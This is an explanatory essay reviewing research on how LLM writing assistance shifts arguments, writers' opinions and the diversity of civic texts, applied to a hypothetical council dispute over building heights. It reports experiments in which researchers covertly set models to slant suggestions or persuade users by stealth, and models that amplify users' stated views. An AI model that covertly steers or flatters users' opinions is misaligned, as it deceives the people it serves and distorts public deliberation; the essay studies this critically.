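A change of voice can also change the argument. In the essays on money, heavy LLM users relied more on statistics and expert opinion, while people who wrote without one drew more on personal experience. If a resident has an LLM revise a letter about the station, the revision might drop the sentence describing the view from their kitchen window, which may be the only fact in the letter that staff did not already know.

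Abdulhai and colleagues report that the models commonly shifted essays on self-driving cars towards support for the cars, and did not consistently make them more neutral. One student had set out both sides before leaning towards the benefits. GPT-5-mini's revision made that stance firmer by removing most of the objections and calling further investment "the responsible course". Another student's opening paragraph had introduced the subject without taking a stance. Gemini, asked to expand it, made it balanced by adding that the cars present "a complex dual potential". These two examples were selected, so they don't show how often either kind of change occurs.

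### Peer reviews and their criteria

Unlike essays of this kind, peer reviews and staff reports apply formal criteria. A detection tool classified 21 percent of the reviews for ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference, as AI-generated, although the conference forbade such reviews. Abdulhai and colleagues selected about 9,000 papers that each had one review classified as fully human and one as fully AI-generated.

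The AI reviews gave an average score of 4.43, compared with 4.13 for the human reviews. The paper's abstract gives the difference as a full point, but it is 0.3. The reviews differed more in their criteria than in their scores. AI reviews praised a paper's clarity about a third less often than human reviews did, and praised its reproducibility (whether others could repeat the work) more than twice as often.

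Both sets of reviews covered the same papers, so differences between papers can't explain this. Differences between reviewers might, since those who hand a review over to an LLM may already have cared about different things. If LLMs also shift the criteria in staff reports, a report on the station could focus more on the cost per home and less on whether residents can understand the plan. Members might not notice, because each criterion would be reasonable on its own.

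### Political opinions that seemed more extreme

In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026), Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues had people rather than software judge the texts. Across three experiments, 2,939 writers in the United Kingdom gave their opinions on political propositions, and 11,091 readers said what they thought of the writers. The main experiment, in June and July 2025, had 1,501 writers and 10,017 readers.

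Each writer received three propositions from a list of 100, on subjects such as healthcare, immigration and climate policy. For each one, the writer did three things:

1. They rated their agreement from 0 to 100.
2. They listed at least two reasons as bullet points.
3. They wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words.

The researchers then gave one of these to Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o, which wrote a paragraph of its own. They asked the writer to edit the AI paragraph until it reflected the writer's opinion, and then to choose between the two.

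Writers edited the AI paragraph in only 23 percent of cases, and most of those edits were minor. They preferred it to their own in 2,835 of 4,503 cases, or 63 percent. They preferred their own in 708 cases and had no preference in the other 960. Convenience can't easily explain the preference for the AI paragraph, because the writers had already written one themselves. About half of those who preferred the AI version said it reflected their opinion better.

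Readers then rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved. The main comparison leaves out the 708 cases in which writers preferred their own text, since they presumably would not have sent the AI version.

| How the writer or text seemed | Change with AI help, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| Informative | +23.4 |
| Optimistic | +9.6 |
| Clear | +9.5 |
| Confident | +7.8 |
| Politically extreme | +4.5 |
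| Open to changing their mind | −0.8 |
| Angry | −3.7 |

An average change of 4.5 points in perceived extremity is modest. But when Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions with what writers had said about themselves, they found that AI help made the impressions less accurate. This suggests that the AI was not simply expressing strong opinions that the writers had put badly. Writers who said that the AI paragraph captured their view were therefore often poor judges of how it would come across. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) note that co-writing with AI can also change the opinions people hold afterwards.

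AI help changed readers' impressions of writers less when the writers supplied more of their own text. Averaged over 20 rating scales, the change was 10.5 points when the AI had only a number and 10.2 when it had bullet points. The change was 6.0 points when the AI had the full paragraph and was told to "improve" it, and 4.8 when it was told to "rewrite" it. A planner who drafts a report and then asks AI to polish it would probably keep more control than one who sends a few notes, though a model has far more room to make changes in a report than in a paragraph.

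AI help also made writers seem more alike, with ratings varying less on 22 of the 29 qualities that readers judged. It raised perceived confidence most for writers whose own paragraphs sounded unsure, adding 18.3 points at the 10th percentile compared with 2.6 at the 90th. This could matter in a public consultation, where councillors often want to know how strongly people feel as well as which side they are on. If every letter about the station sounds confident, councillors will find it harder to spot the residents whom a small change to the plan would satisfy.

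### Warnings, instructions and a filter

Writers did not want to seem more extreme. Asked whether that would be an acceptable change, they gave an average rating of 35, where 100 meant full agreement. Clearer writing averaged 81. Röttger and colleagues therefore tried three remedies.

The first was a warning, tested on a new group of 669 writers who did the same task. Most of them saw a pop-up message before editing the AI paragraph and again before choosing a version. Depending on the message, they read that AI tends to make a writer's political opinion seem more extreme, that it makes writing clearer, or both. No message reliably changed how often people edited the AI text or preferred it, so ignorance of the risk is unlikely to be the main reason people accept such text. A warning that showed writers which sentence overstates their view might work better than a general one.

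The second remedy was an instruction to the AI. In an experiment with 769 writers, whose requests all used bullet points, AI help without any remedy made writers seem 7.4 points more extreme. When the researchers added 113 words to the prompt, explaining the problem and telling the model not to distort the writer's stance, the effect was 6.2 points. The 1.2-point difference is small enough to be chance. The instruction may have helped slightly, but a line like "keep our position unchanged" in a city's standard prompt would be a weak safeguard.

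The third remedy, reranking, worked better. The AI wrote several versions, and a filter chose among them. The researchers had trained two scoring models on readers' ratings from the main experiment. One predicted how readers would place a new AI paragraph on a scale from 0 (against) to 100 (in favour). The other used the writer's bullet points to predict how readers would place a paragraph by the writer. If s is the predicted score of an AI version and t is the predicted score of the writer's own text, then

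δ = |s − 50| − |t − 50|

The value δ is positive if the AI version would seem more extreme than the writer's own text and negative if it would seem more moderate. The filter multiplied the size of δ by 0.688 if δ was positive and by 0.448 otherwise, then chose the version with the lowest result. The weights match the shares of writers who objected to seeming more extreme and to seeming more moderate, respectively.

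Suppose a resident's own letter in favour of 6 storeys would score 70, and the AI writes versions that would score 85, 78 and 60. The filter gives them penalties of 10.3, 5.5 and 4.5, so it picks the version scoring 60, even though the one scoring 78 is closer to the resident's view. Most writers in the study might accept that result, but a campaign group would probably want the opposite weights. Even when a tool is meant to preserve a user's stance, its designers have to decide which errors matter more.

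Reranking cut the effect on perceived extremity from 7.4 points to 3.4, but writers then preferred the AI paragraph in only 48.8 percent of cases, down from 58.9. Readers tend to see the same paragraphs as extreme, confident and clear, so filtering out extremity also removed some of the confidence and clarity that writers liked. Röttger and colleagues conclude that developers will have little incentive to offer less distorting tools unless someone finds a way around this trade-off. A city government buying software for its staff could have different priorities from an individual user and ask for such a filter even if it made drafts less appealing.

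### Trust and persuasion

Two further experiments, in June 2026, tested whether these impressions affect what readers do. In the first, 802 readers played a trust game. For each paragraph, they received 20 pence and could send any part of it to the author. They understood that the author would get three times the amount sent and could send some back. Readers sent 1.56 pence more when the paragraph was AI-assisted.

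In the second experiment, 7,996 readers rated their agreement with a proposition on a 100-point scale before and after reading a paragraph about it. AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers 1.41 points further towards the paragraph's position than human-written ones did. This is a small effect from a single short text, and a councillor who has already taken a public position might not change their view at all.

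The researchers chose half of the paragraph pairs because AI had greatly changed how readers saw the writer, and half because it had made very little difference. The AI version gained 2.49 pence in trust and 2.87 points in persuasion when the change was large, compared with 0.58 pence in trust and no significant gain in persuasion when it was small.

Röttger and colleagues take this as evidence that distortion, rather than AI help in general, makes the text more persuasive. But their measure of distortion averages 20 qualities, including how clear and informative a paragraph seems. AI also changed weak paragraphs the most, so the pairs with large changes may be those in which a poor paragraph became a good one, which readers would have reason to find more convincing. To separate the effect of distortion from that of better quality, researchers would have to make a paragraph sound more extreme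 or more confident while keeping its information the same.

Good writing can give a case an unfair advantage. If the developer of the station lots uses an LLM and the neighbours don't, readers may trust the developer's submission a little more for reasons unrelated to the merits of building 8 storeys. If both use one, the neighbours might benefit more, because AI help improves weak writing the most.

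### How both results can hold

Abdulhai and colleagues counted how many essays took a side, while Röttger and colleagues measured how extreme the writers seemed. Neutral texts can become more common even as the writers of the remaining texts seem more extreme. This would happen if an LLM made undecided writers more neutral and opinionated writers more forceful.

How AI help changes an argument probably depends most on whether the prompt includes the writer's view. In the American experiment, people could give the model an open question without saying what they thought. In the British experiment, every prompt included the writer's position, as a number, a list of reasons or a full paragraph. The Swedish audit, which involved no human writers, also suggests that the prompt matters, because a model's output usually took a side when the prompt did, whatever the model's default.

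This explanation is an inference, because the two experiments also differed in their models, countries, topics and measures, and the American result may partly reflect who chose to use the LLM heavily. A direct test would add a condition to the British experiment in which the AI receives the proposition but not the writer's opinion. If the explanation is right, many of the resulting paragraphs should be neutral, even though the same models sharpen opinions that writers state.

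By the same inference, an official who asks an LLM to analyse building heights near the station, without naming a preferred height, is in roughly the position of the American essay writers. A tenants' group that asks for a submission in favour of 8 storeys is in the position of the British writers. A planner who pastes in three reasons for the 8 storeys their director has already chosen is also giving the model a stance, and the resulting report might sound more certain than the director is.

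Neither experiment asked anyone to draw up options or recommend one, so the results apply better to a report's tone and stance than to the options it lists. Officials may also edit more carefully than paid volunteers, as Röttger and colleagues acknowledge, but professional stakes do not guarantee careful editing. Senior people in their field could see the ICLR reviewers' names, and many reviewers still submitted reviews that the detection tool classified as AI-generated.

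Both effects could occur at the same council meeting. Residents on each side of the station dispute might send letters that sound firmer than their authors feel, while staff present a draft that favours neither side. The town would then seem more divided to members than it is, and the report would seem balanced in comparison with the letters. Some letter writers might have been content with 5 storeys, but members are unlikely to learn that from the letters.

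## Opinion experiments: how AI help changes what the writer thinks

A planner who drafts a report with an LLM may finish with a different opinion of the proposal. That would matter beyond the document, because the same planner answers members' questions at the meeting and may write the next report. To detect such a shift, researchers have to ask people what they think after writing and compare their answers with those of people who wrote without the tool.

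### An assistant that takes a side

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) introduced the design that later studies have followed. The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society, on a page that looked like Reddit, the discussion site. A control group wrote unaided. The other two groups had an assistant that worked like the autocomplete in an email program. When a writer paused for about a second and a half, it showed a continuation in grey, which the writer could accept word by word. The assistant ran on GPT-3, an OpenAI model older than ChatGPT. Without telling the writers, the researchers had instructed it to argue in one group that social media is good for society, and in the other that it is bad.

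Each assistant roughly doubled the odds that a sentence in a post would argue for its side. In a survey afterwards, 45 percent of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 percent of the control group. The favourable assistant shifted opinion by 0.22 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary) and the critical one by 0.19. These effects are small, but the task took about six minutes.

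Few writers noticed the slant. Ten percent of those who already agreed with the assistant said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with 30 percent of those who disagreed with it. Only about 14 percent guessed that the study might be about the assistant's effect on opinions, so a wish to please the researchers probably explains little of the shift.

Jakesch and colleagues wanted to know how much a model could influence people, so they made the slant strong. In early trials, the model went along with writers who argued firmly for the other side, so the researchers had to add a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. An ordinary assistant has no such instruction and would probably reinforce a firm opinion more often than oppose it.

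### Writing with suggestions and reading a list

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people that extended the design. Dolan (2026) describes both experiments for the psychology news site PsyPost in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

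In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardized testing in education. The control group wrote unaided. A second group received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set to favour the tests. A third read a list of the AI's arguments, then wrote without an assistant. The people who wrote with suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than the control group, on a scale where 1 meant no, 3 meant not sure and 5 meant yes. A difference of that size could come from half of the writers moving by one point, or from one in eight moving from no to yes.

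Reading the list had a weaker effect, so new information alone does not explain the shift. Timing may explain some of the difference, since people read the list once, before they began, but saw suggestions throughout the writing. If the result carries over to city halls, a slanted LLM would influence a planner who writes with it more than a councillor who reads the same arguments. But the list in the experiment lacked the authority of a staff report.

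The second experiment had 1,097 participants and four topics: the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The suggestions now came from GPT-4 and leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. Unlike Jakesch and colleagues, the researchers measured participants' opinions weeks before the task, so they could see how far each person moved. Writers with the assistant shifted toward the position in its suggestions, and the control group did not.

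The researchers also warned some participants about the bias before they wrote, and told others about it immediately afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift, co-author Mor Naaman, a Cornell information scientist, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. With 1,097 people split across several groups, the experiment could have missed a small benefit. But the warnings in the British experiment on political paragraphs also failed to change how people edited AI text. A general warning may not help because people do not know which sentences to distrust. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced". Williams-Ceci told PsyPost that warnings might have to appear next to the biased suggestions as people write.

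In the first experiment, roughly 30 percent of the people with the assistant accepted none of its words, and Dolan reports that their opinions shifted too. But in the same article, Williams-Ceci says that attitudes shifted "even including participants who did not actually accept the suggestions". That could mean only that the average still moved with these people included, which could happen even if none of them changed their minds. They also chose to accept nothing, so, like the heavy LLM users in the study of essays on money and happiness, they may differ from the control group in other ways.

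### Reactive writing

A suggestion could influence people who reject it if it changes what they think about next. Bhat and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had just written about social media with a slanted AI assistant. They replayed each session on screen, paused where a suggestion had appeared, and asked what the writer had been thinking. From the answers, they describe a three-step process they call reactive writing.

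1. The suggestion arrives before the writer's own idea is complete. Writers paused to think, and after a second or two there was a sentence to read. "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing," one of them said. "I'm reading the sentence."
2. The writer judges whether to agree with it. Many accepted anything that matched their general view, or at least did not contradict it. One person had planned to write more about the benefits of social media, but accepted suggestions about fake news and harassment because they "weren't wrong".
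3. The writer elaborates on it, adding personal examples or changing the wording while usually keeping the main idea. One participant cut "overall" from "overall, social media is good for society", which made the claim less definite but left the AI's framing in place. Another disliked the assistant's optimism and argued against it, and so wrote about the points it had raised.

The writers felt in control throughout because they could reject or delete anything. One noticed drifting away from a neutral stance but was not worried, because they could always undo the text. But people can only reject the suggestions they see. A council has the same problem when it can vote on a staff proposal but not amend it. The writers could raise other points at any time, but the interviews suggest that they often did not get around to it.

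Bhat and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in 1,291 logged sessions, 829 of them with an assistant. They used an LLM to sort the suggestions and the posts into 20 topics, such as mental health and contact with friends and family. The topic "addiction and distraction" made up 18.6 percent of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5 percent of the text in posts written with that assistant. The table compares the full posts with the parts that people typed themselves.

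| Link between suggestions and writing | Full post | Self-written text only |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in topic frequency that suggestions account for | 85% | 51% |
| Extra words on a topic for each suggestion about it | 4.43 | 1.95 |
| Odds of writing about a topic after at least one suggestion about it | 3.97 times higher | 1.65 times higher |

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 20 percent of people would mention a topic unprompted, the odds are 0.25. Multiplying those odds by 3.97 raises the chance to about 50 percent, while multiplying them by 1.65 raises it to about 29 percent. So people were somewhat more likely to write about a suggested topic in their own words, apart from any text they accepted.

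These numbers probably overstate the assistant's influence. The suggestions continued whatever the writer had typed, so someone who began with addiction would tend to get more suggestions about addiction. Some topics are also obvious enough for a person and a model to raise independently. The comparison between groups is more reliable because the assistants were assigned at random. Compared with the control group, people with the favourable assistant wrote more about global connections, and people with the critical one wrote more about addiction and bullying.

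The logs also show how much attention the suggestions took. Suggestions were on screen for nearly two minutes of a task that took just over four. Writers accepted about 31 percent of their text from the AI but finished only 7.5 percent sooner. A planner who uses autocomplete to save time may instead lose time for thinking.

The three studies' findings agree, but they are not fully independent, because the logs come from the 2023 experiment and Jakesch, Bhat and Naaman worked on all three studies.

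These experiments don't establish why writing changes opinions. Williams-Ceci mentions three possible explanations. People may adjust their opinions to fit what they wrote, to avoid the discomfort of contradicting themselves. They may infer their opinions from what they wrote, as an outside observer would. Or the suggested arguments may come to mind more easily when they answer the survey.

### Could a balanced assistant pull people to the middle?

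The researchers used slanted assistants to make any influence easy to detect, but such assistants are a poor guide to how an ordinary LLM behaves. Bhat and colleagues say that more neutral tools might also capture attention, but that the effect on opinions may depend on the slant.

Models also differ in their default behavior. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026), a study of how models give advice, found that their answers to policy questions largely followed the user's stated opinion. The GPT, Qwen and Ministral models tended to amplify the user's view and Grok to override it, while Claude Sonnet and Muse tended to give no verdict. The choice of model could therefore affect whether a planner comes away more or less certain.

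*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared slanted and ordinary models directly, though in conversation rather than writing. In the latest version of the study, 1,523 Americans considered proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. For most of the proposals, they first had a three-minute chat with a model. The researchers chose models that had leaned left or right on the topic in earlier tests. They told some to argue for a side and others only to stay on topic and behave naturally. The models told to argue moved people toward their side by 10.6 percentage points more than the others did. The ordinary models had no detectable effect, and the result was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance to treat as meaningful.

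This is good evidence that people do not pick up an ordinary model's political leanings in a short chat. It does not rule out a shift toward the middle, because the researchers measured movement toward the left or the right. The study also included a chatbot told to present both sides, but participants could only answer "support" or "oppose", so they could not express a compromise.

A simple model shows how such a pull could escape notice. Let x be the building height a planner favours before drafting a report and m the height on which the LLM's text centres. Suppose that writing with the LLM moves the planner a fraction k of the way from x to m. The planner's new opinion is

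x + k(m − x)

The table applies this to five planners, with k set to one quarter. One LLM writes balanced text centred on 6 storeys, and the other argues for 10.

| Height favoured before writing | After balanced text (m = 6) | After slanted text (m = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| 6 | 6 | 7 |
| 8 | 7.5 | 8.5 |
| 10 | 9 | 10 |
| **Average: 6** | **6** | **7** |

An experiment that compared average opinions would detect the slanted LLM's effect but miss the balanced LLM's, even though the balanced LLM changed four opinions out of five. To find that effect, researchers would have to check whether the planners' opinions had moved closer together. They would also need a control group, because people who give an extreme answer once often give a milder one the next time for no particular reason.

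Balanced text can also shift the planners' average if the text's midpoint differs from that average. Suppose the LLM centred its text on 3 storeys, the middle of the three options (2, 3 and 4) in the report on neighbourhood character. With the same k, the planners' average would fall from 6 storeys to 5.25.

Two other experiments also included a neutral chatbot, but neither settles the question. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 83 people discussed a topic with a chatbot. Opinions changed among 31 percent of those whose chatbot was balanced (only nine people), 59 percent of those whose chatbot always disagreed with them, and 33 percent of those whose chatbot reinforced their view. There was no group without a chatbot, so some of the nine might have changed their minds anyway. The percentages also do not show whether people moved toward the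 middle.

In the other experiment, *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), 299 Americans learned about little-known policies by talking to GPT-3.5. One was the expansion of multifamily zoning, which allows buildings with several homes. The researchers had told the control version to respond as a neutral citizen, yet both Democrats and Republicans who used it became more supportive of the policies that liberals usually favour, including the zoning expansion.

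This is a reason not to assume that neutral instructions leave opinions unchanged. But the experiment had no comparison group without a chatbot, and the survey changed between the two rounds. People could first answer that they did not know enough to say, but afterwards they had to agree or disagree. Most had started with no knowledge of these policies, so some of the apparent shift may be people forming a first opinion. A plain factual description of multifamily zoning might have had the same effect.

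### Public officials and lasting effects

None of these experiments tested public officials. The second task in the study by Fisher and colleagues came closest to an official's work, with the same participants playing a mayor who divides leftover money among public safety, schools, welfare and veterans' services. They proposed a split, discussed it with the chatbot and made a final decision. Democrats who had talked to a conservative version of the chatbot cut the schools' share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the veterans' share by 5.5. Republicans who had talked to a liberal version cut the public safety share by 6.6 points and raised the schools' share by 5.

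The chatbots in the different groups used much the same persuasion techniques, such as appeals to values and repetition, but emphasised different aspects of the budget, which is framing in Entman's sense. The conservative version, for instance, mentioned security more. About 54 percent of the people with a slanted chatbot recognised the slant, but recognising it did not detectably reduce its influence on them.

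A real mayor has to consider a finance director, last year's budget and voters. Officials who write reports have similar constraints, several of which should make an opinion shift less likely. A planner usually knows more about zoning than the participants knew about their topics, and Jakesch and colleagues chose social media partly because people's views on it were not too entrenched. A director reviews the planner's draft, and the planner is writing on behalf of the city. If people change their minds because they take what they wrote as a sign of what they believe, a planner can instead attribute the text to the requirements of the job.

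That protection would be weaker if the third explanation is correct and suggested arguments come to mind more easily. A planner who has spent a week on a draft about shadows and traffic may think of those first when a councillor asks about the station, no matter who the draft was for. The director's review might not help either, because the director reads the same draft.

These experiments offered writers a phrase or a sentence at a time, but officials may also ask an LLM for a full draft. When Röttger and colleagues gave people whole paragraphs, the writers left most of them unedited. Someone who asks for a full draft is closer to the people who read the list of arguments about testing. They elaborate less on the AI's ideas, which might weaken the effect on their opinion. The text would still contain more of the AI's framing, even if the official's opinion had hardly changed.

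Researchers also don't know how long any shift lasts. The writing experiments measured opinions soon after the task, but not weeks later. The best evidence on longer use comes from *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a field experiment for which researchers recruited 3,160 people to use a chatbot in their daily lives. After four weeks of ordinary use, some participants got a version that covertly argued against their opinion of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever it could bring up the subject without arousing suspicion. Eight weeks of this moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

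The small figure is reassuring about casual use. Most conversations probably gave participants little reason to discuss basic income, so they may have seen the arguments only occasionally. The large figure comes from a survey at the end of the study, and some of that effect may have faded within days. Unlike either group, a planner drafting the station report spends hours writing about one subject and then defends the report at a meeting.

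As a personal precaution, Naaman writes down some thoughts before turning to AI for help. A planner could likewise note a preferred building height, and the reasons for it, before opening the LLM. The note would not prevent a shift in opinion, but a planner who favoured 8 storeys on Monday and 6 on Friday could use it to check whether the evidence had changed.

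## Comparisons across texts: whether AI-assisted writing converges

If an LLM gives a hundred towns the same three building heights as options, no town considers buying vacant lots for public housing, so nobody learns whether that works. This can happen even if every report is accurate and none favours tenants over homeowners. If the three heights rest on a mistaken rent forecast, all hundred councils make the same mistake. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) cites research suggesting that decisions can get worse overall when everyone relies on the same algorithm, even the best one available.

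Whether texts converge is therefore a separate question from whether they are biased. Convergence isn't always bad, since a hundred towns probably should have the same rule on fire exits.

### Measuring convergence

The most common measure is the similarity between pairs of texts. Researchers take the embeddings of two texts, a and b, and calculate the cosine similarity of these lists of numbers:

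similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (|a| × |b|)

Here |a| is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in a. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but suppose three station reports have the two-number embeddings (3, 4), (4, 3) and (5, 0). The first and second reports have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96. The similarity is 0.60 for the first and third and 0.80 for the second and third, so the average is 0.79. If an LLM's edits move the third report to (4, 3), the average rises to 0.97. We cannot tell from the average whether the reports now share a recommendation or only a tone.

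Spread is a better measure for anything that can be placed on a scale, such as a building height or a reader's rating. Suppose planners in five towns would recommend 3, 4, 6, 8 and 9 storeys unaided, and 5, 6, 6, 6 and 7 with an LLM. The average is 6 in both cases, but the standard deviation falls from 2.3 storeys to 0.6.

Researchers can also count distinct ideas, although a simple count misses ideas that survive only at the margins. Suppose a hundred towns choose among five remedies for high rents, with 20 towns recommending each. After they adopt an LLM, 80 recommend taller buildings and 5 recommend each of the others. All five ideas are still there. The effective number of ideas takes their shares p into account:

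effective number = e^(−Σ p ln p)

The measure of variety falls from 5 to about 2.2, so the recommendations are now about as varied as if the towns had split evenly between two remedies.

### Similar answers from different models

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) compares language models' answers to 100 open-ended requests based on real chatbot conversations. Each model answered every request 50 times, and the main analysis covers 25 models. In 79 percent of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked to describe a phone case, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both produced the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our".

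For comparison, answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Jiang and colleagues call this only a reference for the scale. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) show in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that it is a weak one, because any two answers to the same question share a subject and much of their vocabulary. They reanalysed answers from 43 of the original models and picked out pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as one metaphor comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. Even these pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20 and 32 percent scored above 0.8.

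The original pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but much less than the first comparison implied. By the same logic, two station reports could easily score 0.7 even if one recommends 3 storeys and the other 10.

Counting the ideas gives a clearer result. About 90 percent of the original answers to a request for a metaphor involving time mentioned a river, and the rest used dozens of rarer comparisons. People might also favor the river, since it is one of the oldest metaphors for time. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison, but suspected that LLMs had written most of what they received.

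The rarer ideas matter in practice because a user may be able to get them by asking. When the researchers told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the most common idea fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent of the answers they could classify. But the effective number of ideas did not rise significantly. A planner who asks for unusual options may see the standard one less often without getting a wider range.

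These results also weaken the case for using a second model to check the first, as does the Swedish audit, in which most models ranked the proposals in much the same order. But budgets and soil conditions limit the choice of a building height in a way that they don't limit the choice of a metaphor, so models that agree on a height might simply be responding to the same facts.

### Style

Among people who write with an LLM, the evidence on convergence is strongest for style. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking a boss for leave. The researchers gave 65 randomly chosen writers autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o.

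The average similarity between Indian and American texts on the same subject rose from 0.48 without AI to 0.54 with it. The Indian writers' AI-assisted texts shifted toward unaided American writing by 0.22 standard deviations, while the Americans' assisted texts shifted toward unaided Indian writing by 0.12. A program trained to guess the writer's country was right 91 percent of the time on unaided texts and 84 percent on assisted ones. On the emails alone, its accuracy fell from 83 to 60 percent, even though an email about leave contains few references to national food or festivals. Corrected grammar doesn't explain the change, because errors fell by similar amounts in both groups.

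One writer working without AI described Diwali, the Hindu festival of lights, by mentioning the worship of the goddess Laxmi and the lighting of earthen lamps. A writer with AI also mentioned lamps, but added "family gatherings and joyous celebrations", which would fit almost any festival. A council would learn less about a street from a resident's consultation letter if the letter lost this kind of detail.

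The statistical tests make the result look more certain than it is because they treat thousands of pairs as independent observations, although each text appears in dozens of pairs and only 118 people took part. But *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), an analysis of academic writing, describes a much larger study with a similar result. Sourati and others examined 880,000 texts and found that LLMs made the style more uniform while the core content stayed the same.

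Staff reports already vary less in style than residents' letters, because councils want their reports to read alike. Shoreline, for example, prescribes the first words of a recommendation. Convergence in style therefore matters more in residents' letters, which have no template.

### Arguments in petitions and public comments

Convergence of arguments would affect a council more directly, but there is less evidence for it. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes a study of 2,200 college admissions essays in which each additional human essay contributed more new ideas than each additional GPT-4 essay. Changing the prompts and settings did not remove the gap. If the same is true of letters to a council, the hundredth AI-written letter will add few new ideas to the first ten, even if each letter is better than its sender could have written alone.

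Petitions are real civic writing and are closer to local politics. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) used differences between countries in access to a platform's AI writing tool to estimate its effect. Access raised the average similarity between petitions by 0.056, or 23 percent of the earlier average of 0.240. Comparing countries accounts for trends that affected all of them. But the similarity score combines style and substance, so petitions about a bus route and a hospital could score as more alike merely because they use the same phrases.

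*DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) examined style and framing separately from specific claims. When a US federal agency proposes a rule, it must invite public comments and respond to the significant ones. The researchers asked five models how the proposed rules in 558 such proceedings should change, then compared the answers with the public's comments. In the basic tests, the models' style and ways of framing an argument matched those of human commenters between 65 and 82 percent of the time, but only 18 to 30 percent of the models' specific claims matched a claim that any commenter had made.

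The table compares GPT-5 mini's claims with those of the public. The first two rows cover the requests made in the claims, and the others cover how the claims are argued.

| Type of claim | People | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends modifying the proposal | 43.8% | 85.9% |
| Opposes the proposal | 30.4% | 5.1% |
| Argues about procedure | 15.7% | 60.3% |
| Argues from values | 26.6% | 4.5% |
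| Argues from experience | 5.8% | 0.8% |

Amending a proposal is a middle course between accepting and rejecting it, so these figures are among the best evidence of balance-seeking in policy writing. But the researchers asked the models how a rule should change, which invites amendments, while the public was asked more broadly for "data, views, or arguments". A fairer test would also ask the models whether the agency should adopt the rule at all.

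The wording of the question explains less of the difference in how much of a proposal the models and people address. The models commented on 78 to 99 percent of a proposal's provisions, while people concentrated on 46 percent. If two hundred residents all write about the shadow a tower would cast on one playground, the council learns what they care about most, but it would not learn this from a set of AI comments that gives every clause a paragraph.

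Telling a model to write as a labour union changed its stance more than its arguments. Giving GPT-5 facts from comments on other rules worked better, raising the share of its claims that matched a human claim from 18.1 to 24.7 percent. A planner using an LLM to anticipate tenants' objections would probably do better to give it the transcript of a tenants' meeting than to tell it to think like a tenant.

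Models wrote these comments alone, and a person using a model would often add their own facts. Spangher and colleagues also compared models with people rather than AI-assisted people with one another, so their results are more about missing arguments than convergence.

### Minority views in AI summaries

A council that receives a thousand letters may read only a summary of them, and that summary can omit views the letters express. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models for this problem. The researchers trained a scoring model on people's ratings of AI summaries, then used it to estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well a summary represented each opinion that went into it.

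The researchers collected 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives. They also asked people whether their view differed from most Americans' views. Summaries were less representative of those who said yes, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. When the researchers instead used software to find unusual opinions, the gaps were 0.03 and 0.04. Randomly chosen groups differed by only 0.001 to 0.002, so the small size of the minorities doesn't explain the gaps.

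The two methods identified largely different people. Some who felt alone in their view had written much the same thing as everyone else, while a person who argued that tariffs are good because they restart conversations about race did not feel part of a minority. A council that protected only residents who describe themselves as a minority would miss arguments like this.

The gaps are small, and the scoring model's ratings correlated with human ratings at only about 0.48. The study also has no human-written summaries produced under the same conditions, and any short summary gives less room to rare views. But an average can hide a serious omission. If one long-time resident of the station town writes that a buried stream runs under the vacant lots, that letter may matter more than two hundred about traffic. Staff could ask the LLM to list separately the points that only one or two people raised.

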